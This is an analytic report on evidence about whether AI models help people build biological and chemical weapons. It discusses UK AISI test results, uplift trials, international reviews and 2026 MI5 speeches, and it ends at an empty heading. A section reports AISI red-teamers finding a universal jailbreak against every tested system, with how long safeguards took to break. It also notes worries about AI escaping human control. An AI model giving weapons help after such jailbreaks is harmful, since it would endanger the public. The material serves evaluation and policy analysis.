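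Nuclear weapons may warrant stricter treatment, since more of the essential knowledge is still secret. The yearly reports Biden ordered had a section on whether the testing methods were adequate. Officials could still publish a version of that section, with the number of models tested and the dates, without naming a model or revealing a score.

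## The UK AI Security Institute's published measurements

The British government has published more of its own test results on biology and chemistry. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released by its AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. Most of the report consists of scores, and it isn't a threat assessment. AISI named no attackers, gave no probability of an attack and told readers not to treat the document as a forecast.

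### A testing body in a civilian ministry

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was the contact address for the October 2023 assessment. It began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name on 14 February 2025. Ministers said then that it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and with the wider national security community. AISI is also involved in a new centre set up by MI5, the domestic security service.

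Before the Trends Report, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It still shares findings directly with "leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments", as its chemical and biological team describes in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). Intelligence analysts can therefore presumably see more of AISI's findings than the public can. It is not obvious that AISI receives intelligence in return, since it attributes the Trends Report's findings to its own tests and some outside research and does not mention intelligence.

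The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised an "authoritative picture of what frontier AI systems can and cannot currently do". AISI more modestly called the report a snapshot and warned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to the real world.

### Models against scientists

AISI compared AI models with experts using two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In 2022, models did about 40% worse than the biologists. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model did 60% better than them. Models were further behind in chemistry but catching up quickly.

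The 60% is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so a model that does 60% better gets about 61% of the marks. The low human score suggests that the questions cover many fields, and a scientist who knows one well may do badly in others. Some of the experts qualified through work in biosecurity policy. A model can therefore beat this group's average and still know less than the right specialist.

Some of the questions are about troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. A model first beat the experts at this in mid-2024, and every frontier model AISI now tests does so. The best model scored about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. AISI also tested models on photographs like those a beginner might take in a laboratory, with questions in a beginner's words. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on the three sets of picture questions, and models first overtook them in mid-2025.

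These troubleshooting results are relevant to the argument about tacit knowledge, but they show only that the written advice was good, not that it would work in practice. Other AI models graded the answers, and AISI says it is still working on how to check such graders.

### Protocols, plasmids and beginners

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, explains how AISI tests whether a model can write one. Short questions can't show this. AISI scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Models first passed that mark in late 2024. AISI then had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check the scores, but it did not report how many.

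AISI also asked people without expertise to write a protocol for recovering a virus from genetic material. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with those who had only the internet. This is the strongest evidence of uplift in the report because it has a comparison group, which the 2023 studies lacked.

Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 does not multiply the success rate by 4.7. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 9, and the AI group's success rate would have been about 34%, or 3.4 times as high. If 40% had succeeded, the AI group's rate would have been about 76%, just under twice as high. AISI did not publish the two success rates or the number of participants, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

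Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely", which treats 4.7 times the odds as 4.7 times the probability. It also said that AISI had tested this ability in a real laboratory, but the 4.7 figure is based on what people wrote, and the laboratory work checked selected protocols.

AISI reported that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers and mentioned no comparison group. The link between use and success could also be because more motivated participants both asked more questions and worked harder.

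Models did worst at designing plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could find the necessary sequences in online databases, even from general instructions, but struggled to complete a whole design and, for example, joined sequences in the wrong order. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (October 2026) cited this weakness when the finding was ten months old, and the models tested dated from October 2025 or earlier.

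| AISI test | Main result | Where AISI measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | Best model about 60% above experts | On paper |
| Troubleshooting questions | Best model almost 90% above experts | On paper |
| Protocols written by models | Feasible from late 2024 | On paper, with some checked in a laboratory |
| Protocols written by non-experts | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one | On paper |
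| Plasmid design | Good at finding sequences, poor at complete designs | On a computer |
| Novices doing experiments with AI | They "can succeed" | In a laboratory, with no figures published |

### How well the safeguards held

AISI's staff also posed as attackers and tried to get forbidden answers out of models. They found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that works across many harmful requests, for every system they tested. The answers they got this way were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

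Some models' safeguards have become harder to break. AISI compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older model's safeguards with a publicly known method. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, which is reasonable, although a novice can also copy a method that an expert has posted online.

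Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI found that protection was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. Safeguards were often easier to bypass for requests outside biology, so the 7-hour figure does not show similar protection against requests about chemical weapons. More capable models were not reliably safer either. In a public competition covering many kinds of harmful request, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

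These tests measure whether a model complies, and AISI cautioned that compliance may not indicate risk. A model might give a forbidden answer that is wrong or that a beginner can't use.

### What AISI withholds

AISI named no models or companies in its results because it wanted to show trends, not rank products. It withheld the content of high-risk tasks and parts of its methods to prevent misuse. It also left out the number of people in a study, which preventing misuse does not explain.

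Because AISI doesn't name the models, readers can't tell whether the one that beat the biologists had strong safeguards or weak ones that basic tricks could bypass, and the danger would be quite different in the two cases. They also can't compare AISI's score for a model with the score its developer published.

Readers can still check a fair amount of AISI's work because it published the experts' scores, the number of times it repeated each test (usually ten), the models' release dates, and its general approach to the question sets and protocols. Other researchers can build similar tests and compare the results. The overall direction of AISI's findings already has outside support, since models also beat experts on public biology benchmarks.

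AISI disclosed two reasons its figures may be too low. It often lacked the access or time to get the best performance out of a model. For some older models, it tested a later version but plotted the score at the original release date, which makes the early models look better and progress look slower.

### A newer test with named models

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study AISI published in October 2026, does name the models. The team, from AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from a published description. Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor, with no internet access, and was given the training data and either the original paper or only its abstract.

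They chose three tools, and scored each copy against the original on a single measure:

- For a commercial tool that designs molecules, whose code is secret, all four agents averaged between 99% and 102% of the original's score.
- For ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, the best attempts ranged from 82% (Qwen3.8-2.4T) to 112% (Claude Opus 5).
- No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, a more complex program that generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but only by looking up known structures instead of building the tool.

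An attempt cost $13 to $31 on average. The results for the commercial tool are less impressive than they look, because they measure the share of its output that made chemical sense, and a molecule can make chemical sense without having any useful effect. The agents may also have remembered parts of ProteinMPNN, which has been public since 2022. An automated check found possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts.

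The study is relevant to the US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 proposal for detailed rules on which parts of a biological design tool to publish. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found that withholding the code may not be enough, at least for simpler tools. But their agents received the training data, which an outsider might not have, so the results also strengthen the case for controlling sensitive data. The study had no human participants, and it doesn't show whether a beginner could make use of a copied tool.

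### The trial with 153 beginners

The best public evidence about beginners in a laboratory comes from outside government. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off.

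The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together imitated the work of making a virus, using harmless materials. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they chose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

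| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A "typical" task, estimated by a statistical model | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

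The first row gives the main result, which is based on nine successes. Its interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, so "no significant difference" does not mean that AI had no effect. The last row has the same upper limit by coincidence. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. The team calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

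The other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. Participants with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them than of the other group reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, except one. These findings deserve less weight than the main one because the team devised the model behind the 1.42 after seeing the data, and the clearest result for growing cells leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

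Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a fivefold increase, but a 2.6-fold increase at the production stage would raise the chance of a completed attack by the same factor.

The trial had some ties to both industry and AISI. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, and the funders had two seats on the advisory board that authorised publication. The board also included Alex Anwyl-Irvine, whom AISI lists as a contributor to the Trends Report. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

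### How both sets of results can be true

AISI's 4.7 and the trial's 0.79 are compatible because they measure different things. AISI counted feasible written instructions, while Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory work, and someone with excellent instructions can still fail in the laboratory. Five people in the trial succeeded without AI, so AISI's remark that novices "can succeed" with it is weak evidence of uplift.

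The results do seem to differ on one point. AISI found that heavier users of AI did better, while Hong and colleagues found no clear link between AI use and success at growing cells. Their estimate was imprecise, though, and does not rule out a fairly strong link.

Tacit knowledge may explain only part of the gap between results on paper and in the laboratory. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's notebooks and chat records with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had a plan that could have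 worked, so up to 41% of them succeeded.

Bad advice from the models caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect more uplift in new trials. Their prediction is plausible, but better answers to old questions don't prove that beginners will get further in the laboratory.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They rely on their group's combined experience of about 60 years. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which surprised the trial's researchers. But it also counts against them, because more than 90% of participants in both groups failed to complete the core tasks.

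Few other studies can help settle this. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, who had never done such work. The pilot had at most ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

### What the tests leave out

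All of these studies measure capability and contain no information about who wants a biological weapon, how many such people there are, or whether any of them use AI. Paid volunteers are also imperfect stand-ins for attackers, who might be more determined but would have to hide their work.

The tests also cover only part of the path to an attack. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and had them do separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Nobody had to obtain restricted materials or deliver a weapon. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

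AISI's protocol study and both laboratory studies recruited beginners, so they also leave a gap in the evidence about people with some training. A trained biologist starts much closer to success and might need help with only one or two steps. The Trends Report is mainly about biology. AISI published fewer results on chemistry, and it does not list radiological or nuclear weapons among its areas of testing.

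## Assessments that governments published without secret intelligence

AISI also houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments requested the report, a review of published research, at the Bletchley summit in 2023. In the United States, the National Academies, private institutions that advise the government on science, studied AI and biology for the Pentagon. A Chinese standards committee has published a framework on AI risks that covers weapons knowledge. These documents show roughly how much governments can learn about the danger from open evidence alone.

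### Who stands behind the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, who had commented on the British discussion paper of 2023, chairs the review. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025 and had 96 contributors. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 and had more than 100. The UK government commissioned it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

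The 2026 edition has an advisory panel with nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". Bengio and colleagues specify elsewhere that these are 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The number of countries fell from 30 in 2025 because the United States, which nominated a Department of Commerce official that year, has no nominee on the 2026 list. China is on both lists.

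The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the independent writers had full discretion over the text. Both editions carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of the governments that supported them. Statements about biological weapons in either edition are therefore judgements by scientists, not the agreed view of 30 governments.

### The 2025 edition: experts, novices and classified research

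In January 2025, the strongest new evidence was about how AI could help experts. OpenAI had tested its o1 model on planning a biological weapon, and evaluators rated the model's plans above those of people with PhDs 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4, although o1 often left out crucial safety information. OpenAI concluded that its models could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its rating of the biological risk from "low" to "medium".

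Preferring one plan to another doesn't show that either would work. OpenAI had not assessed how useful the model was to novices, and no one had yet published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with a chatbot's instructions. Yet Bengio also wrote that the evidence suggested AI "amplifies weapons risks by helping novices". That goes further than these results support, partly because "novice" typically meant anyone with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject, so a biology graduate could count as one.

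The executive summary says a full assessment was difficult "because much of the relevant research is classified", an unusual caveat for a review of published science. In the chapter on biological and chemical attacks, Bengio listed three kinds of confidential evidence: who the malicious actors are, the technical obstacles they face, and the results of some AI safety tests.

Bengio also considered AI less likely to widen access to nuclear and radiological weapons, mainly because the materials are hard to get. British officials may have left nuclear weapons off their 2023 list for the same reason, but they did include radiological weapons.

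### The 2026 edition: when developers could not rule out a danger

The biggest change in the second edition, which came in stages, is in what AI companies had done. In October 2025 an update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), judged that AI "could soon" help users develop biological weapons, on evidence that was "limited and contested". In November a second update (Bengio, Zeng and Zhu, 2025) reported that three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards because their own tests could not rule out such misuse.

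Bengio and colleagues named the companies in the 2026 edition:

- OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "high capability" models as a precaution, while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence".
- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level, because it could not exclude that further testing would show the model had crossed a danger threshold.
- Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk, and added protections.

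Each of these companies found only that it could not rule out that its model would enable a novice to make a weapon. That is a much weaker result than finding that the model would do so, and it depends partly on the size of the test.

**The figures in this example are invented.** Suppose a company gives ten beginners its model and another ten only the internet. Four people in the AI group and two in the internet group write an adequate plan. The AI group's success rate is twice the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to more than 8, so the company can't rule out either no effect or a threefold increase. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 1.4 to 2.8, and the company could rule out a threefold increase.

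It is still sensible to add safeguards when uplift cannot be ruled out, since a mistaken precaution does far less harm than a mistaken release. But the companies' decisions to add them are not proof that they found uplift.

There was some direct evidence of uplift by then. Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which models without safeguards gave people "substantial assistance", compared with the internet alone, on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Their source was the same Anthropic document that explains the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, mostly without statistical significance. Bengio and colleagues thought those studies were too small, might have had unrepresentative participants, and had become outdated as models improved.

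The chapter also mentioned a study, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, that had not yet reported results. This was almost certainly the trial with 153 beginners, in which AI made no significant difference to completing the core laboratory tasks. Its results appeared the same month, too late for the review. With those results, the chapter would probably have been more cautious about how much AI helps beginners.

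| Question | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What had developers done? | One raised its risk rating to "medium" | Three added safeguards as a precaution |
| Whom does AI help? | Experts, on test evidence; novices, by inference | Still under debate |
| Is there a comparison of novices with and without AI? | On written plans, mostly with no significant benefit | Yes, with mixed results |
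| Can AI supply tacit knowledge? | Robots might capture some laboratory skills | Yes, "some kinds" |
| What is secret? | "Much of the relevant research" | Data, particularly on states' use of AI |

The row on tacit knowledge departs from the 2023 British assessment, which listed such knowledge among the barriers that would persist. Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, but acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" about the effect on risk in practice. Like AISI's troubleshooting questions, this test measured only the quality of the advice.

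The 2026 executive summary also no longer mentions classified research. It instead describes how hard it is to judge whether material barriers still hold attackers back. The point about classification moved to a box inside the chapter, where it is more specific and emphasizes how states use AI. The report does not explain the change. Far more public test results were available by then, so secrecy may have seemed a smaller part of the problem.

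Many of those results came from the companies themselves. The 2026 edition charts models' scores on weapons-related tests using data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and notes that developers report results in varying detail or withhold them. Readers of the open literature depend on what the companies choose to publish, much as readers of an intelligence assessment depend on what an agency chooses to include.

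### What the National Academies found about biological design tools

Biden's 2023 executive order told the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biosecurity. The result was the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), written by a committee of twelve that included specialists in infectious disease, computing and biosecurity. The National Academies announced it in March 2025 (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*).

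The National Academies said the committee "did not access classified information" and that its report was "not intended to be a threat assessment". The committee studied biological design tools and excluded general chatbots, except as a way to operate other software, so its findings have little bearing on whether ChatGPT could help a beginner.

The committee asked what AI adds to existing capabilities and wrote this quantity as ΔAI, a narrower version of uplift. The National Academies summary gives an answer for each of three tasks of increasing difficulty:

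| Task | What the tools could do in early 2025 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Design a toxin or other simple molecule | They could do it | Harm would probably stay local |
| Make an existing pathogen more harmful | They might predict a few specific features | Too little data, and too many interacting causes |
| Design a new virus | They could not do it | No known dataset to train on |

The committee expected toxins to cause local harm at most, because they don't spread from person to person. But it warned that redesigned toxins might get past DNA suppliers' screening. In the 2025 edition of his review, Bengio cited a study in which some screening software missed many AI-designed sequences, but updated software could detect around 97% of them.

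The committee attributed the limits on the harder tasks mainly to a lack of suitable data. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. No comparable dataset exists for viruses. Scientists have deposited more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but they have measured how the variant behaves for only a small fraction of them. A model trained on sequences alone has little basis for learning which genetic differences affect a virus's behavior.

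Gene therapy, which uses a family of harmless viruses to carry treatments into cells, is a useful test of this argument. Researchers have comparatively good data linking these viruses' sequences to the cells they enter, but the National Academies found that AI could not reliably redesign the viruses in one attempt. Scientists still had to generate many candidates and test them in repeated rounds. If legitimate laboratories with good data and no need for secrecy find this hard, an attacker is unlikely to find a more complex virus easier to redesign.

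The second obstacle was the physical work of building and testing, since AI helps most with ideas and design. The committee wrote that more capable biological models did not affect this bottleneck, though better automated laboratories might reduce it. In 2023, British officials had similarly judged that physical supply chains would remain an obstacle.

### How quickly one finding aged

The committee's summary states that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. Less than a year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers had used a biological model to generate "a significantly modified virus from scratch". The virus infects bacteria, not people. The quoted phrase is ambiguous, since a virus can hardly be both modified and entirely new.

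This result undercuts the summary but not the committee's formal conclusion, which is worded more carefully and covers only agents that could spread and cause an epidemic or pandemic. A virus that infects bacteria is not such an agent. Bengio and colleagues added that some models can generate designs for new pathogens more harmful than natural ones. They gave one reference for this and no details, and a design on a computer may not work, as they noted about AI designs in general.

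The committee had expected its findings to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance which developments should prompt a new assessment. One of its examples was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the bacterial virus met that condition, because "predictably" is a strict requirement, but it came close enough to justify a new assessment.

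If missing data is what prevents AI from designing dangerous viruses, collecting better data will weaken that protection. Yet the committee urged American agencies to build large, public, AI-ready biological datasets, because a lack of data also limits AI in medicine. It treated new datasets as the best early warning of new capabilities and suggested weighing their risks against their benefits, but it left the agencies to decide which data not to collect or publish.

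Access to biological AI tools is already fairly open. Bengio and colleagues cited a study that found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing tools. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about 14% of the best-performing tools had high misuse potential and were free for anyone to use. In another survey, only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 sets out principles and precautions, with less analysis of evidence than the other two documents. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, a standards body, released it on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that China's national computer emergency response centre, research institutes and companies drafted it, and named no intelligence agency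 among them.

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, already included the risk that AI might help malicious actors get nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. It also included a rule that developers must not train models on sensitive data from high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024).

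Version 2.0 went further and warned of a "loss of control" over knowledge of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and over the ability to make them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described this warning as part of a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks than the first version had. "Loss of control" here most naturally means that dangerous knowledge spreads beyond the people who are supposed to have it, although the phrase often refers to AI systems that escape human control. The list includes missiles, which few terrorists could build, and leaves out radiological weapons.

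The assessment's reasoning, as China Daily summarised it, starts from how developers train models. They often use very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This plausibly explains how a model could learn something dangerous, but it does not measure uplift.

The explanation also shows why the training rule in version 1.0 is hard to follow. Broad datasets may contain weapons knowledge, which a developer would have to find and remove before training, and some of it is ordinary science. Others may also undo the removal. In 2025 Bengio described biological models whose developers had left out dangerous viral sequences, which other people then added back for beneficial research. Anyone can do this with an open model, and Chinese companies release many of the most capable open models.

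Still, the Chinese drafters, the National Academies committee and the US Department of Homeland Security all identified training data as a place to intervene. The department's report had also called for keeping sensitive data from developers. Their agreement is more informative than three similar warnings would be, because it concerns a practical measure that researchers can test.

### What open evidence settled and what stayed secret

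Two findings about AI and biological weapons did not require secret intelligence. Public tests established that leading models can match or beat specialists on many written questions relevant to biological weapons. The National Academies committee also made a strong case that, in early 2025, the available design tools could produce toxins but not a pandemic virus.

The open reviews give a picture close to that in the British assessment of 2023, in which AI helps people assemble knowledge but practical barriers remain. This similarity is not independent confirmation, because British officials listed published research among their sources. The open reviews differ mainly in giving more detail, including which model did what, against whom, and where the experts disagree.

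The questions the writers could not answer from open sources were mostly about people. Bengio listed who malicious actors are and what actually stops them, and the 2026 edition added how states use AI. The National Academies committee wrote that intent "cannot be separated from capability" in assessing biosecurity risks, but it examined only capability.

Classified files may not contain all the missing answers. When Bengio wrote in January 2025 that much of the research was secret, the US government had not yet reached its deadline for planning classified chemical and biological tests of AI. Much of the secret material was therefore probably older weapons research and intelligence about attackers, with relatively few results on what chatbots add to attackers' abilities.

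Bengio and colleagues explained that researchers often use harmless substitute tasks because studying AI's help with real weapons could break national laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Those treaties also bind government laboratories, so even officials who can read every secret report may still have to guess how far success on a substitute task carries over to a weapon.

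## What the heads of MI5 and MI6 said in late 2026

In late 2026 the heads of two British intelligence agencies, whose work includes finding out who wants a biological weapon and whether they use AI, spoke publicly about the danger. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, which deals with threats inside the country, spoke on 13 October. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad, spoke on 5 December. Because these were speeches rather than threat assessments, neither had to give a probability or a confidence level, and press reports mention none.

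### What MI5 has seen and what it fears

McCallum gives an annual threat update at MI5's London headquarters. In 2026 he spent much of it on Russia and Iran, and said that MI5 now devotes more resources to state threats than it did in the Cold War. His remarks on AI mix what MI5 has observed with what it fears.

*MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) quotes McCallum as saying that MI5 has "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methodologies". In 2023 the British government had written only that AI "has the potential" to help terrorists, so his statement that some have tried is new. But "seeking to exploit" leaves open whether the AI gave useful answers, and so whether there was any uplift. "Attack methodologies" could cover anything from choosing a crowded street to making a bomb, and nothing in the phrase points to CBRN weapons. The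 reports of the speech do not give the number of cases, the groups involved or the dates.

According to Constantin, McCallum's greatest worry about the misuse of AI is that it could change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes "change the stakes" as his own words. The phrase is vague, and might mean that more people could make a biological weapon or that the same people could make a worse one, which would call for different defences. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) is more specific, and describes the greatest concern as terrorists developing bioweapons "or even creating new pathogens".

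Constantin also wrote that this misuse "has not happened yet", which is the most important qualification in any account of the speech. The words are Constantin's, not a quotation from McCallum, and they could mean several things. The narrowest reading is that nobody has carried out a biological attack with AI's help, which was already public knowledge. A broader one is that AI has not yet made a difference to anyone's bioweapons work. The broadest is that nobody has tried, which would be the most informative but also the hardest for any agency to know.

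Some of the press coverage blurred these distinctions. The summary of Khanna's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) describes terrorists as "already exploiting AI for attack capabilities", which presents an attempt as a success. CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) opens with a warning that AI could supercharge "a wide array of threats from states and terrorists". In the remark that Reuters quoted, McCallum used "supercharging" only for the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, so the word covered defence as well as attack. Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, thought the speech "read like the script of a spy movie" and listed "AI-empowered bioweapons" directly after the terrorists MI5 had caught. That sentence does not make clear that the terrorist cases had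 happened and the bioweapons had not.

### What changed from 2025

The October 2025 update was mainly about MI5's growing workload. MI5 (2025) introduced it as an account of the agency's biggest shifts since the 11 September 2001 attacks, with "near record volumes of terrorism investigations" and fast-rising state threats. McCallum said in the update that terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and target reconnaissance. He gave more attention to the longer-term danger that autonomous AI systems might escape human control.

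He raised that danger again in 2026, saying that nothing in history had prepared people for "an actor which is smarter than we are". The main changes were that he now put biological weapons first among the possible misuses of AI and announced a new body to study the subject.

The phrases "weapons research" in 2025 and "attack methodologies" in 2026 are too loose to show that the evidence weakened between the two years. The first sounds closer to CBRN weapons, so the change could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the evidence had weakened even as the warning grew stronger. But weapons research might mean looking up knives or homemade explosives, and a speechwriter may simply have wanted a fresh expression. Unlike a speech, a written assessment under the rules for British analysts would have had to explain any change in a major judgement, so comparing speeches from year to year is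 a poor way to follow the threat.

McCallum may have ranked biology higher because he had new intelligence. He could also have been responding to public events. AI models had improved a great deal in those twelve months, and Anthropic had published its own cases of biological misuse five weeks earlier.

### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

The new body is the AI Threat Assessment Centre, or AITAC, and it sits inside MI5. Constantin lists three organisations from which it draws experts:

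- AISI
- the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime
- the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend themselves against hackers

McCallum said its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities". This suggests that he thinks some claims about AI are exaggerated, though he did not say whose.

There is a good case for such a centre. AISI can measure whether a model helps a beginner write a laboratory protocol, but it does not know how many people in Britain would want to use one. MI5 knows something about those people but has much less reason to understand the biology. A useful estimate of the risk needs both kinds of knowledge, and until now no public document has shown anyone combining them. Farah Pandith, a specialist in extremism, endorsed the centre in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’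 of Security Threats* (2026), writing that such initiatives "make sense". Her example of the threat, however, was an AI-generated newsreader that supporters of Islamic State had created. This is weak evidence about weapons that need a laboratory, because making a fake newsreader takes only a computer and an internet connection.

None of the organisations on Constantin's list works mainly on chemical or biological weapons. AISI's chemical and biological team may supply some of that expertise, but the group still looks better suited to dealing with cybercrime and fraud than with the danger McCallum ranked first.

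The centre serves the government, and the accounts of its launch mention no plan to publish anything. It is MI5's third such unit, after those for terrorism and state threats. There is a precedent for limited openness, since the terrorism unit sets a public national threat level but keeps the analysis behind it secret. A single threat level for AI would mean little because it would have to cover fraud, hacking and pandemics at once. A short public judgement on each kind of weapon, with a probability term and a confidence level, would be more useful and need not expose a source.

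### One version of the truth

Asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would give government "a single version of the truth". Constantin, who took the remark from Politico Europe, added that departments might otherwise offer competing views.

He has a point. The science department wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and if it tells a minister one thing and the security agencies say another, the minister can pick whichever answer suits the policy. Officials may also use the same words for different risks, and Britain has too few people who understand both AI and biology for every department to employ its own.

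Experts on AI and biological weapons disagree about questions that a committee can't settle, such as how much tacit knowledge matters and how quickly models will improve. **The figures in this example are invented.** Suppose AISI's scientists put the chance of some event at 10% and MI5's terrorism analysts put it at 50%. On the British scale these are "highly unlikely" and a "realistic possibility". If the centre averages the two and reports 30%, the minister reads "unlikely", a judgement that neither team holds. The minister also isn't told the most useful fact, that two informed groups disagree widely and someone should find out why. The scientists might have been estimating the chance of a finished weapon, and the analysts the chance of any attempt to make one.

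A joint assessment does not have to work like this. AITAC could give ministers one document that sets out the dispute, as American agencies did over the origin of COVID-19, and McCallum may have meant only that. His phrase came in an answer to a question and is not a rule of procedure. It is still unfortunate, because junior analysts who hear that the product is a single truth may be slower to put a dissenting view in writing.

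### Metreweli at the Doha Forum

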